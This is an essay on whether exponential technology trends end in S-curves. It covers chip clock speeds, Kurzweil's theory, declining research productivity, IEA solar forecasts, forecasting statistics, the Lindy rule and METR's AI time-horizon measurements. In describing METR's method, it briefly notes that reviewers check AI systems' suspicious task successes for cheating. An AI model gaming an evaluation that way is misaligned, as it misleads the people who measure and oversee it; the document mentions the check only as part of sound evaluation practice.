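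The formula shows why engineers gave up clock speed in particular. With V fixed, a transistor that is 1.4 times smaller and 1.4 times faster uses as much power as the old one, so a chip with twice as many of them uses twice the power. If the clock stays the same, power rises by a factor of only 1.4. Chips already produced almost as much heat as a fan could carry away. Power density had risen 30-fold in about twenty years, according to Horowitz and colleagues, largely because designers raised clock speeds faster than transistors improved. They did this by splitting the work into smaller steps, but there is a limit to how small the steps can usefully be.

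If clocks had kept doubling every 2.7 years after 2004, they would now run at more than 1,000 gigahertz. They don't because the threshold voltage does not scale, a problem that Dennard's 1974 paper had pointed out thirty years before the stall. The paper gave the industry no date for the stall, however. When Intel launched the Pentium 4 in 2000, it expected the design to reach 10 gigahertz eventually, but the chip never got past 3.8.

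Designers turned to running more operations at once. Two processing units at half speed can do as much as one at full speed, and they need less energy because slower circuits can work at a lower voltage. If the voltage can drop by 30%, the pair uses about half as much power as the single fast unit. This only helps when the work divides into parts that can run at the same time. A program in which 5% of the steps must come one after another can never run more than 20 times faster, however many processors it has. The work in neural networks divides very well, which is why AI gained so much from parallel hardware that did little for programs such as word processors.

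### Kurzweil's claim that S-curves add up

Ray Kurzweil had already built a general theory on this kind of succession in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He divides the history of computing into five "paradigms": electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits. Each follows an S-curve. When one nears its limit, a new one takes over, which "turns the S curve of any specific paradigm into a continuing exponential". He expects this to continue because better tools help people make the next generation of tools, and because a more useful technology attracts more money.

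Kurzweil claimed that computing power was growing faster than exponentially. He plotted computing power per $1,000 for 49 machines from the 20th century, and found that it doubled every three years before 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. He expected the doubling time to keep shrinking. He also accepted that Moore's law was an S-curve that would end by 2019, and named three-dimensional circuits as the obvious successor.

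The essay's formula gives about 2.5 billion calculations per second for $1,000 in 2000 and predicts about 10,000 trillion in 2023, which is 22 doublings, with the doubling time falling from 1.2 years to 0.9. In late 2022, Nvidia's RTX 4090 graphics card cost $1,600, or about $1,000 in 2001 money, not including the rest of the computer. It could do 83 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which is 15 doublings from the 2000 figure, or one every 1.5 years. Counting 4-bit operations instead, a very generous comparison, gives 19 doublings, or one every 1.2 years.

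So computing did keep growing exponentially after clock speeds stalled, which is a success for Kurzweil, but even on the most favorable count its growth rate was no higher than in 2000. He predicted that around 2023, $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain, which he put at 20 million billion calculations per second. It actually bought between 1/240 and 1/15 of that. He came closer on supercomputers, which he expected to reach that level by 2010, and the first did so in 2012.

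Kurzweil was also partly wrong about which technology would come next. Manufacturers now stack memory in many layers, but most of the gain in processing came from running work in parallel on fairly flat chips. He had assumed that circuit speed would double with every doubling of transistors, but that speed doubling stopped within a few years of the essay. He had also stressed, however, that the brain gets its power from slow parts working in parallel, and chip design then moved in roughly that direction.

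Aircraft are a bigger problem for the theory, because he says it applies to "all of technology". He could reply that speed is the wrong measure, since airlines care more about the cost of carrying a passenger, just as he prefers computing per dollar to transistors per chip. That is reasonable, but most people in 1965 would have picked speed, and a theory is hard to refute if its author can pick the measure afterwards.

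### When a successor arrives in time

The successors that did arrive in time were usually old inventions. Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a jet engine in 1930, fifteen years before a jet took the official speed record. Long before its power crisis in the 2000s, the chip industry had one in the 1980s, when processors went from using about one watt to more than ten. It solved the problem by switching to CMOS, a type of circuit that used roughly a tenth of the power. Horowitz and colleagues date the invention of CMOS to 1963, about twenty years before the industry needed it for most processors.

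An invention doesn't survive for twenty years unless someone finds a use for it. Early CMOS was slow but suited digital watches, where battery life mattered more than speed. The first jets used too much fuel for airlines, but air forces in a world war were willing to pay for it. Gamers bought graphics processors for years before AI researchers began using them. In each case, some customers wanted the new technology while it was still worse than the old one for most purposes.

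Faster aircraft lack such customers. Scramjets work, but an aircraft that flies at Mach 4 costs far more than one that flies at Mach 2 and does little that a missile or a satellite can't. Companies can't get from the present technology to a profitable version of the next one in small steps. Superconducting circuits are in a similar position. Laboratories have run them at hundreds of gigahertz, but they need cooling to near absolute zero, and parallel chips gave most buyers the extra computing they wanted without such cooling.

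AI looks more like chips than aircraft in this respect, because customers are paying for each small improvement. It is harder to tell whether a better method already exists, as CMOS did. Alexander points out that researchers keep finding new ways to generate training data when the old supply runs short, and that nobody knows how long they can continue.

### The rising cost of each doubling

Keeping chips on schedule has also taken far more research over time. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

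Bloom and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of people working on it. For chips, they use a steady growth rate of 35% a year, equivalent to doubling every two years. To estimate the number of researchers, they added up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers and divided it by the average income of male college graduates. This gives the number of researchers the money could have hired, not a headcount, since some of the money paid for laboratories and machines. The number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while the growth rate stayed the same, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year.

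The size of the fall depends heavily on whose research counts. If each firm's spending is weighted by the share of its patents that are about semiconductors, the fall is a factor of 8. For Intel alone it is 347, but this mostly reflects how small Intel was in 1971, when it did only 0.4% of the industry's research. The authors also acknowledge that missing some early spending would exaggerate the fall. Researchers in a crowded field may also duplicate each other's work. Halving the growth in effort to allow for this, which the authors consider extreme, would still leave about a fourfold fall.

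The pattern also appears outside the chip industry. Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity was falling by about 5% a year for crop yields, and that research effort across the American economy had risen 23-fold since the 1930s without any lasting rise in productivity growth. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by the economists Philipp Boeing and Paul Hünermund found similar results outside the United States.

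Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that this should surprise no one. Chips had by then gone through about 25 doublings since 1970, and there is no reason why going from 32 million times the original level to 64 million times should be as easy as going from one to two. Measured by the number of transistors added, each researcher now achieves far more than in 1971. Both descriptions are accurate, but forecasts of an intelligence explosion are about doublings, so percentage growth is the relevant measure here.

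Critics can conclude from this that exponential growth doesn't sustain itself. The line on the Moore's law chart stayed straight partly because companies treated it as a target and spent whatever it took to stay on it. Another 43 years at the same pace would need an 18-fold increase in research, to more than 300 times the 1971 level. One industry can grow that much by drawing people and money from others, but the world as a whole can't.

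Proponents can point out that transistor counts doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort came with roughly five doublings of output. On the simplest model that fits these numbers, if effort had frozen in 2014, each doubling of transistor counts would have taken about 14% longer than the last. The slowdown would have been gradual and easy to miss at first, with five more doublings before the doubling time rose from two years to four.

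The exchange rate matters even more if computers can do the research themselves. Research effort would then rise with computing power, doubling about five times as often as the chip industry needed to stay on schedule, and growth would speed up. This probably wouldn't happen first in chips, because chip designers have to test new methods in factories that cost tens of billions of dollars and take several years to build.

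## Solar power and the difficulty of predicting when growth will slow

Forecasters of solar power expected growth to slow too soon, whereas most of the mistaken forecasters in the cases so far expected it to last too long. For about fifteen years the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, projected that the amount of solar capacity added each year would soon level off. Yearly additions instead rose more than thirtyfold between 2010 and 2025, and the IEA expects the first clear drop in 2026.

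### The projections and what happened

The table compares some projections from the IEA's best-known publication, the annual *World Energy Outlook*, with what happened later. Figures are in gigawatts (GW). One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor, though solar panels reach their rated output only in full sun. The projections come from DW's *Is the IEA underestimating renewables?* (2018), Energi og Klima's *Why IEA still misses out on the solar expansion*, pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) and a 2025 column by Gabriel Lopez, Dominik Keiner and Christian Breyer in pv magazine.

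| Edition | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Under 10 GW added per year, about 85 GW in total by 2017 | 97 GW added in 2017 alone, about 400 GW in total |
| 2015 | 34 GW added per year on average, 1,066 GW in total by 2040 | Total passed 1,000 GW in 2022 |
| 2016 | 47 GW added per year on average | 97 GW added in 2017 |
| 2018 | Additions declining to 90 GW a year by 2035 | 109 GW added in 2019, about 135 GW in 2020, 634 GW in 2025 |
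| 2022, net-zero scenario | Additions peaking at 657 GW a year in 2040 | 634 GW added in 2025 |

The scenario in the last row is the oddest. The IEA built it by working backward from net-zero carbon emissions in 2050, so it was meant to describe very fast change, yet its peak is barely higher than what the industry installed in 2025. By SolarPower Europe's count of 664 GW, given in pv magazine's *Global solar additions reached 664 GW in 2025* (2026), the industry has already passed that peak, fifteen years early.

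The Dutch researcher Auke Hoekstra made these errors famous by plotting each year's projection on one chart. Actual additions climb steeply, while each projection starts at that year's figure and stays nearly flat. The IEA kept raising the starting point to match new data, but its next projection was similarly flat.

### Why the projections were too low

The IEA defended its approach in *Is exponential growth of solar PV the obvious conclusion?*, written around the start of 2019. Solar additions had grown by 27% a year for five years. At that rate they would double every three years, passing 200 GW in 2020 and 2,100 GW in 2030. The IEA pointed out that nobody had ever built power plants on that scale. It also saw government policy as the main cause of past growth. The targets of the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and India together required only about 70 GW a year, so without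 stronger policies the market might "stagnate or decline".

In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found a contradiction in the IEA's main scenario, which had the world adding roughly 100 GW of solar a year for twenty years after 2018. Solar panels are mass-produced, and each doubling of the total number ever made has cut their cost by 20 to 25%. In the IEA's scenario, the total would have risen from about 500 GW to 2,500 GW, a little over two doublings. Panels would therefore have become 40 to 49% cheaper, yet annual purchases would not have grown.

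The IEA underrated a feedback loop. As manufacturers make more panels, they find cheaper ways to make them. Cheaper panels are worth buying in more places, and the extra sales pay for more factories. Kizhakedath (2026), in *Solar PV Installation Costs Fall 88% Since 2010*, reports that the cost of building solar plants fell 88% between 2010 and 2025. Capacity doubled about six times over that period, so the cost fell by around 30% per doubling, which is faster than Koomey's range.

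In a comment on pv magazine's 2018 article, a reader, James Wimberley, said he could beat the IEA with a "toy model" that extended the growth rate of the previous five years, the 27% a year the IEA had dismissed. Starting from 97 GW in 2017, the model gives 199 GW for 2020, which was about 47% too high. For 2025 it gives 656 GW, within 4% of the IEA's count, while a flat line at 100 GW was too low by a factor of six. For 2026 it gives 834 GW, but the IEA now expects 547 GW.

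### The IEA's defense

DW reported that the IEA told critics the *Outlook* contains "scenarios, not forecasts or predictions". The agency said much the same in *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025). Each scenario shows what would follow from a set of assumptions. Evans (2026), in *IEA*, explains that one scenario in the 2026 edition counts only policies already in law or in force, while another adds those that governments have firmly worked out. If governments then do more than a scenario assumes, the gap between the scenario and the outcome isn't a forecasting error.

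This defense has some merit, since governments did do far more. In 2008 China set a solar target of 1.8 GW for 2020, and by the end of 2016 it had raised the target to 105 GW. But the defense doesn't rebut Koomey's argument that additions should have grown even under fixed policies, because costs were falling.

It also doesn't cover the forecasts that the IEA publishes separately and labels as forecasts. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, the IEA expected annual solar additions to fall from 109 GW to just over 90 GW, according to PV Tech's *IEA upgrades renewables forecast as solar PV continues to break new records*. They rose to about 135 GW. Between 2020 and 2022, the IEA raised its forecast for all renewable power by 76%, according to Carbon Brief's *IEA’s renewables forecast grows 76% in two years after ‘largest ever’ revision*.

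Some of the critics DW interviewed suspected political bias toward fossil fuels and nuclear power. Bias may have contributed, but commercial analysts also underestimated solar growth. PV Tech's *IEA may still underestimate solar despite forecast revisions* reports that in 2019 the consultancy Wood Mackenzie expected yearly additions to top out at 120 to 125 GW through 2024. The industry passed that level in 2020. BloombergNEF, a research firm whose customers include many solar investors, has admitted that its forecasts were almost always too low.

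### The bend in 2026

Global solar additions grew by 32% in 2024 and 12% in 2025, according to PVTIME's *Global PV Additions Set for First Two-Decade Fall in 2026*. Øvrebø (2026) reports in *Kina-brems gir fall i ny solkraft* that the IEA expects additions to fall by 14% in 2026. BloombergNEF expects additions of 556 GW that year, down from its August forecast of 649 GW.

The main cause is China's decision to stop guaranteeing fixed prices to new solar plants in June 2025 and make them compete in auctions. China installed over 60% of the world's new solar capacity that year. Developers rushed to finish plants before the deadline (IEA, *Global Energy Review 2026*, 2026), then slowed down. BloombergNEF expects China to install 37% less in 2026 than in 2025. Part of the drop comes from plants that would have opened in 2026 but opened early. Global additions would average about 590 GW a year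 over 2025 and 2026, still slightly more than in 2024.

A second cause will probably last longer. Solar panels in one region all produce at the same time of day, so as their number grows, the price of midday electricity falls and grid operators have to switch some of them off. BloombergNEF sees several large markets reaching that point. The IEA had described this effect in 2019, when it calculated that solar would become less competitive in India after passing 10% of the electricity supply. It had correctly identified two limits on growth, policy and the falling value of midday power, but couldn't tell that they would take effect at 600 GW a year instead of 100.

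This time the IEA predicted the slowdown. In October 2025 it forecast that installations would slow slightly between 2026 and 2028, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). It deserves some credit for that, though repeating the same prediction every year would eventually make it right. Touriño Jacobo (2026), in *IEA forecasts 3.6TW of new solar PV by 2031*, reports that its latest forecast is for 3,600 GW over six years, or about 600 GW a year. That is another nearly flat line from the present level, like those in Hoekstra's chart. BloombergNEF broadly agrees, and expects 658 GW in 2030.

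The IEA's critics may now be making the opposite error by overestimating solar growth. In April 2025, Lopez, Keiner and Breyer expected yearly solar additions to reach 1,000 GW before or around 2030, and thought they might reach 3,000 GW during the 2030s.

### Testing forecasts on many technologies at once

One technology can't show whether extending a trend is a good method in general. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested the method in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), using the costs of 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer hardware, energy and beer, with between 10 and 39 years of data for each. They used hindcasting, which meant fitting a formula to the data up to some past year and comparing its forecasts with the costs that followed.

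They compared six formulas, of which two matter most here. Moore's law in its general form makes cost fall by a constant percentage each year, and Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, makes it fall by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production:

- Moore: cost = C₀e^(−mt)
- Wright: cost = C₁x^(−w), where x is the total number of units ever made

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was nearly as accurate. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. If production x grows at a rate g, both formulas describe the same curve, with w = m/g. Solar modules became about 10% cheaper each year while production doubled about every three years, so they became about 26% cheaper with each doubling.

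A more complicated formula, which used both time and production, fitted past data well, but its forecasts were so poor that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison.

Using data ending in 2009, Nagy and colleagues forecast that home solar electricity would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11. The uncertainty is a factor of two after eleven years and about five after twenty-one. The forecast is useful, but it depends on the trend continuing. Nagy and colleagues acknowledge that their database has too few cases in which production stopped growing exponentially, and those cases would matter most for a dispute about S-curves.

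Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors should be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it moves by the usual amount plus a random shock, and the shocks never wear off. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, the expected squared error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m),

measured in units of the estimated variance of the yearly shocks. The first term in the second bracket, τ, comes from future shocks piling up. The other, τ²/m, comes from having misjudged the slope of the trend. With five yearly changes to go on, the two contribute equally five years ahead, but twenty years ahead the misjudged slope accounts for 80% of the squared error. A short record is therefore a much bigger handicap for long forecasts than for short ones, even if the trend never bends.

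Farmer and Lafond tested this on 53 technologies, with 6,391 forecasts of up to twenty years, and found that a version of the formula matched the actual errors well once they allowed shocks in neighboring years to be correlated. They estimated about a 5% chance that solar modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013. Modules cost $0.82 per watt in 2013. A steady 10% annual decline would have brought the price to about $0.27 by 2024, but it had fallen to around $0.10.

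Farmer and Lafond's sample makes their method look somewhat better than it is. They started with 66 technologies and used the full record to remove 13 that hadn't clearly improved. One of these was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the 1960s couldn't have known to exclude it. Farmer and Lafond also found that fast-improving technologies had larger shocks. On their fitted line, a technology improving by about 10% a year has typical shocks of about 10%, and one improving by 50% a year has shocks of about 40%. Fast trends are thus less predictable than slow ones, though their direction may still be clear.

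Lafond later helped compare the two laws again, with error bars, in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Wright's law predicted only slightly better than Moore's. When one forecast was badly wrong, the other was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. Knowing how much people produced, the supposed mechanism, did little more to prevent large errors.

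Progress can also speed up unexpectedly. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study, found that the cost of reaching orbit closely followed Wright's law, but that from around 2010 each doubling of the mass launched brought larger savings.

### How badly early data fix a ceiling

The tests above extend trends that have no ceiling, but fitting an S-curve also requires estimating a ceiling. In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) tested how well this works. They generated artificial data from known logistic curves, added random errors, and fitted about 35,000 curves to the results. Because they knew the true ceilings, they could measure how far off each fit was.

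Their rule of thumb is that if the data cover at least the first half of the curve, and each point is accurate to within 10%, the fitted ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. The first half ends at the inflection point, so a forecaster can't apply the rule before then.

The uncertainty about the ceiling grows very quickly when less of the curve has been observed. For example, twenty evenly spaced measurements might start at 1% of the ceiling, each with a typical error of 10%. If they run up to half the ceiling, the standard error on the ceiling is a little over 20%. If they stop at a tenth of the ceiling, the standard error is a factor of more than ten. A ceiling just above the present level then fits the data almost as well as one a hundred times the present level.

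Solar power shows that future growth can be hard to predict even after it appears to slow. If 2025 was the inflection point of a logistic curve, the ceiling is twice that year's total capacity, or roughly 5,000 to 5,600 GW. The IEA forecasts that capacity will pass that level by 2030, with about 600 GW still being added each year. Either the forecast is too high or the curve isn't logistic, and one bad year in China is poor evidence for deciding which.

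### Alexander's essay and the Lindy rule

In a May 2026 essay for Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander used the solar forecasts to argue that people expect S-curves to level off too early. He ranks those forecasts second in a mock hall of fame of such errors. Third place goes to United Nations projections that repeatedly show birth rates leveling off in countries where they keep falling. First place goes to a curve fitted to the length of tasks AI systems can complete, which the next model released soon exceeded.

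He claimed that solar deployment grows at the same rate every year, but growth had already fallen from 32% to 12% the year before he wrote. His main point still holds, because the IEA had been predicting a slowdown since annual additions were below 20 GW.

Alexander wants anyone who predicts that growth will slow to say what process they are modeling. An epidemic is the easy case. If each patient at first infects three others, the number of people infected at one time stops growing when two-thirds of the population is no longer susceptible, because each patient then infects only one other person on average. A forecaster who knows how fast the disease spreads and how many people can catch it can predict this from early data, before growth slows.

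For someone with no model, he proposes Lindy's law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it already has. He illustrates this with a geyser that has a sign showing the time since its last eruption. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely, but if it last erupted ten minutes ago, one within the hour is quite likely.

The rule follows from assuming that the present is a random moment in the trend's life. Call the trend's age a, and let u be the fraction of its life that has passed, with every value of u between 0 and 1 equally likely. Its total life is then a/u. It lasts at least x more years if a/u is at least a + x, which means that u is at most a/(a + x). So:

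- chance of lasting at least x more years = a/(a + x)
- chance of ending within x years = x/(a + x)

Alexander dates the current AI trend from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Under this rule, the chance that it ends within two years is 2/(7 + 2), or 22%, and the median remaining time is seven years. He calls this the average, but the mean is infinite because very long lifetimes don't become rare quickly enough. The 80% range for the remaining time is about nine months to 63 years.

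The answer also depends heavily on when the clock starts:

| Starting point | Age in 2026 | Median time left | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012, when a neural network won a major image-recognition contest | 14 years | 14 years | 12.5% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, the first models trained to reason at length before answering | 2 years | 2 years | 50% |

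All three dates are defensible, and the rule doesn't specify which to use. It can be just as hard to say when a trend has ended. The IEA calls the 2026 fall in solar additions the first in more than a decade, but the data firm GlobalData calls it the first since 2018, according to Power Technology's *Global solar PV additions to fall in 2026 for first time* (2026). On GlobalData's figures, the current trend would be dated from 2018.

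The rule would have done reasonably well on solar power. In 2010, someone who dated the growth from about 2000 would have given it a median of ten more years, and on the IEA's figures it lasted fifteen more. The rule would have done badly on speed records for crewed aircraft in 1965. They had been rising for 59 years, so it would have given only a 16% chance that they would stop rising within eleven years, which they did. A few famous trends can't show whether the rule's percentages are right on average. A fair test would have to include the many trends that ended before anyone thought them worth studying.

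People also probably ask the question when a trend has become important enough to argue about, rather than at a random moment. If the number of essays about a trend doubles every year until the trend ends, about half of them appear in its final year, so a typical essay is written much closer to the end than the rule assumes. This doesn't mean AI is near its limit, since interest can also grow for decades while a trend continues, as it did with computer chips.

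Known limits are a more serious problem for the rule. The biological limit on births made the 1960 population formula certain to fail by about 2002. The rule would have given a 2% chance of failure by then, based only on the 1,960 years of estimates that the formula fitted.

Alexander offers the rule only for cases of real ignorance and would presumably accept this correction. But the correction applies to AI too, because some of what drives AI progress is well understood, including the cost of building data centers. An input that quadruples every year grows about 16,000-fold in seven years, and an estimate of what that would cost is better evidence of whether the trend will last that long than the trend's age is.

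## AI time horizons and the attempt to fit an S-curve to them

Scott Alexander ranked an S-curve fitted to AI time horizons first among premature S-curves. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a given probability, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the measure in March 2025 and found that time horizons were growing exponentially. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania fitted the S-curve to METR's data and concluded that the inflection point had passed. About two weeks later, METR added to its data a model whose time horizon was more than three times the S-curve's ceiling.

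### From task results to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method, which has six steps:

1. METR assembles self-contained tasks that a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals with about five years of experience to attempt the tasks under much the same conditions as the AI systems. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses an estimate instead.
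3. It runs each AI system six times on every task, and reviewers check suspicious successes for cheating.
4. For each system, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
5. The length at which this curve crosses 50% is the system's time horizon.
6. METR plots the horizons against release dates and fits a straight line to their logarithms. The slope of the line gives the doubling time.

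The curve in step 4 is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half whatever β is. If β is 1, the system has an 80% chance on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and a 20% chance on tasks four times as long.

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, though people often take it for the time an AI system can work alone. AI agents usually finish several times faster than the people who were timed on the same tasks. Success rates also vary among tasks near the horizon, rather than all being 50%. METR put the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people who were timed started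 each task without knowing its background, like a new hire or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the code would have been faster.

### Doubling times from 2019 to 2026

METR's first analysis found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) mentioned a possible speed-up to a doubling every four months in 2024. An exponential fitted the early data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejected a logistic curve because it saw no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data can change the estimated ceiling enormously when the data cover only the left side of the curve. Debecker and Modis had found the same problem in their artificial data.

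In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models using 228 tasks, up from 170. The table gives some of these horizons in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The Claude models are Anthropic's, and the others are OpenAI's.

| Model | Released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
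| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 (81–411) | Not in this release |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

Most of the intervals extend about a factor of two either way. The upper end for Opus 4.5 is much further from the estimate because the model could already do so many of the tasks. When a model passes nearly every task, METR learns little about how much harder the tasks would have to be before it failed.

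Changing the tasks also changed the estimated trend, although no AI system had improved in the meantime. For models released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 days (129 to 211) to 131 days (107 to 161), mostly because the estimates for GPT-4 went down and the one for GPT-5 went up. For models released since 2024, it fell from 109 days to 89. For the whole period since 2019, it stayed at 196 days, but METR hadn't retested any model from before 2023.

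The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), uses new and harder tasks. It estimates that time horizons double every 3.6 months and that the best public model has a horizon of 27 hours. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold if they double every seven months.

### The S-curve fit of February 2026

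In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's original time-horizon estimates for 15 models that were at the frontier when they came out, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. They chose the ceiling, steepness and midpoint that gave the smallest squared errors. The best curve had its inflection point on 6 June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, which means a typical error of about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential.

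The S-curve's advantage comes largely from fitting raw minutes instead of their logarithms. If a curve predicts half the measured horizon, the squared error is about 7 for GPT-4, at 5.4 minutes, and about 7,500 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 173 minutes. The second error counts a thousand times as much, although both predictions are wrong by the same factor. The newest models therefore almost entirely determine the S-curve's shape. METR fitted its line to logarithms, where both errors count equally, so the early models also influenced it.

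Least squares works best when every point is about equally uncertain, which favors fitting logarithms over raw minutes. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is about forty times as wide as its interval for GPT-4 in minutes, but about equally wide in logarithms. The S-curve also passes within about 5 minutes of a typical point, even though METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes, so much of what the curve fits so closely must be noise. Raw minutes can still be the right choice for other purposes, since someone deciding whether to hand over a three-hour job cares about hours, not percentages.

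The ceiling follows from the inflection date, because a logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection point. METR measured time horizons of 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July, so the curve must pass through roughly 100 minutes at its inflection point on 6 June. That puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

METR had already published a higher figure than this on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the preprint, when it estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 289 minutes on the same original tasks. The interval's lower bound was 110 minutes, so Opus 4.5 alone couldn't rule out the ceiling. But it had come out within a week of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and including it would have pulled the end of the curve toward the midpoint of the two models' estimates, around 230 minutes.

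Claude Opus 4.6 followed in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Even the bottom of that interval is above the fitted ceiling. METR had changed the tasks by then, and the new ones had raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. Raising the ceiling by the same percentage brings it to about 5.2 hours, still just below the interval. The 27 hours that METR reported in November is about eight times the original ceiling.

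### Base ability and reasoning

Ge and colleagues also had a theory of why growth should slow. They divided progress into two technologies. One is the base model, which developers had improved for years with more data and larger networks. The other is reasoning, meaning extra training that teaches a model to work through a problem before it answers, which OpenAI introduced with o1-preview in September 2024. For models that reason, they wrote

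horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning),

where base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. On this model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024 and reasoning would pass its own on 6 June 2026.

When quantities are multiplied, their growth rates add, so when the first factor levels off, the second can keep the product growing quickly for a while, and the product may look like one smooth exponential. Ge and colleagues proved this for any fixed number of S-curves with evenly spaced inflection points. The product grows exponentially until the first inflection point, grows more slowly as each further factor levels off, and stops growing soon after the last. This resembles Kurzweil's succession of paradigms, but he assumed a new one would always arrive, whereas here the number of factors is fixed in advance, so growth has to end.

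There is less evidence for this second model than for the first. It uses six adjustable numbers to describe the progress of 15 AI models, no more than seven of which had reasoning training. It also places the inflection point for reasoning more than six months after the last data point, where S-curve fits are least reliable. Its squared error was 204, lower than that of METR's exponential but much higher than that of the simple S-curve.

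These error figures aren't really comparable, as another fit by Ge and colleagues shows. In that version both factors grow exponentially, and its error was 2,875. It could have matched METR's curve almost exactly with a very small reasoning term, which would have brought its error near 340. Its error was so much larger because they fitted it to successes and failures on individual tasks but measured the error in minutes. METR's exponential had a similar disadvantage, since METR fitted it to logarithms rather than minutes.

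Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They say that the comparison of errors isn't fair, that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, and that their assumption about multiplying still needs checking. They consider continued exponential growth plausible, and say they aim to show how fragile the existing forecasts are. Their later version for the International Conference on Machine Learning has a title much more confident than these caveats, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. Its abstract still has the inflection point in the past and adds a call for better ways to evaluate AI forecasts.

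The two-part model stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattened. Doubling GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon of 173 minutes every 196 days gives a little over six hours by that July. Opus 4.6 had already reached about twice that in February. So both the two-part model and METR's seven-month exponential were too low even before the two-part model's plateau began.

Results from the later models refute the inflection date of June 2025 and the ceiling of three and a half hours, but not the prediction that growth in time horizons will end, which almost nobody disputes. They also don't settle whether continued growth needs new breakthroughs on the scale of reasoning. The claim that it does is hard to test, because anyone can look back at a year of growth and call whatever caused it a breakthrough. To test it, someone would have to say beforehand how far present methods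 can go.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon METR would measure by the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then had the longest measured horizon, at about five hours, and extending the trend since 2019 gave a little under 20 hours by year's end. Because the horizon might have been doubling faster recently, Cotra raised this to a median of 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

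Seven weeks later Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its time horizon. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person longer than eight hours, it had solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. Cotra no longer found it plausible that AI agents would still fail half the time at 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Cotra's new guess for the time horizon at the end of the year was over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

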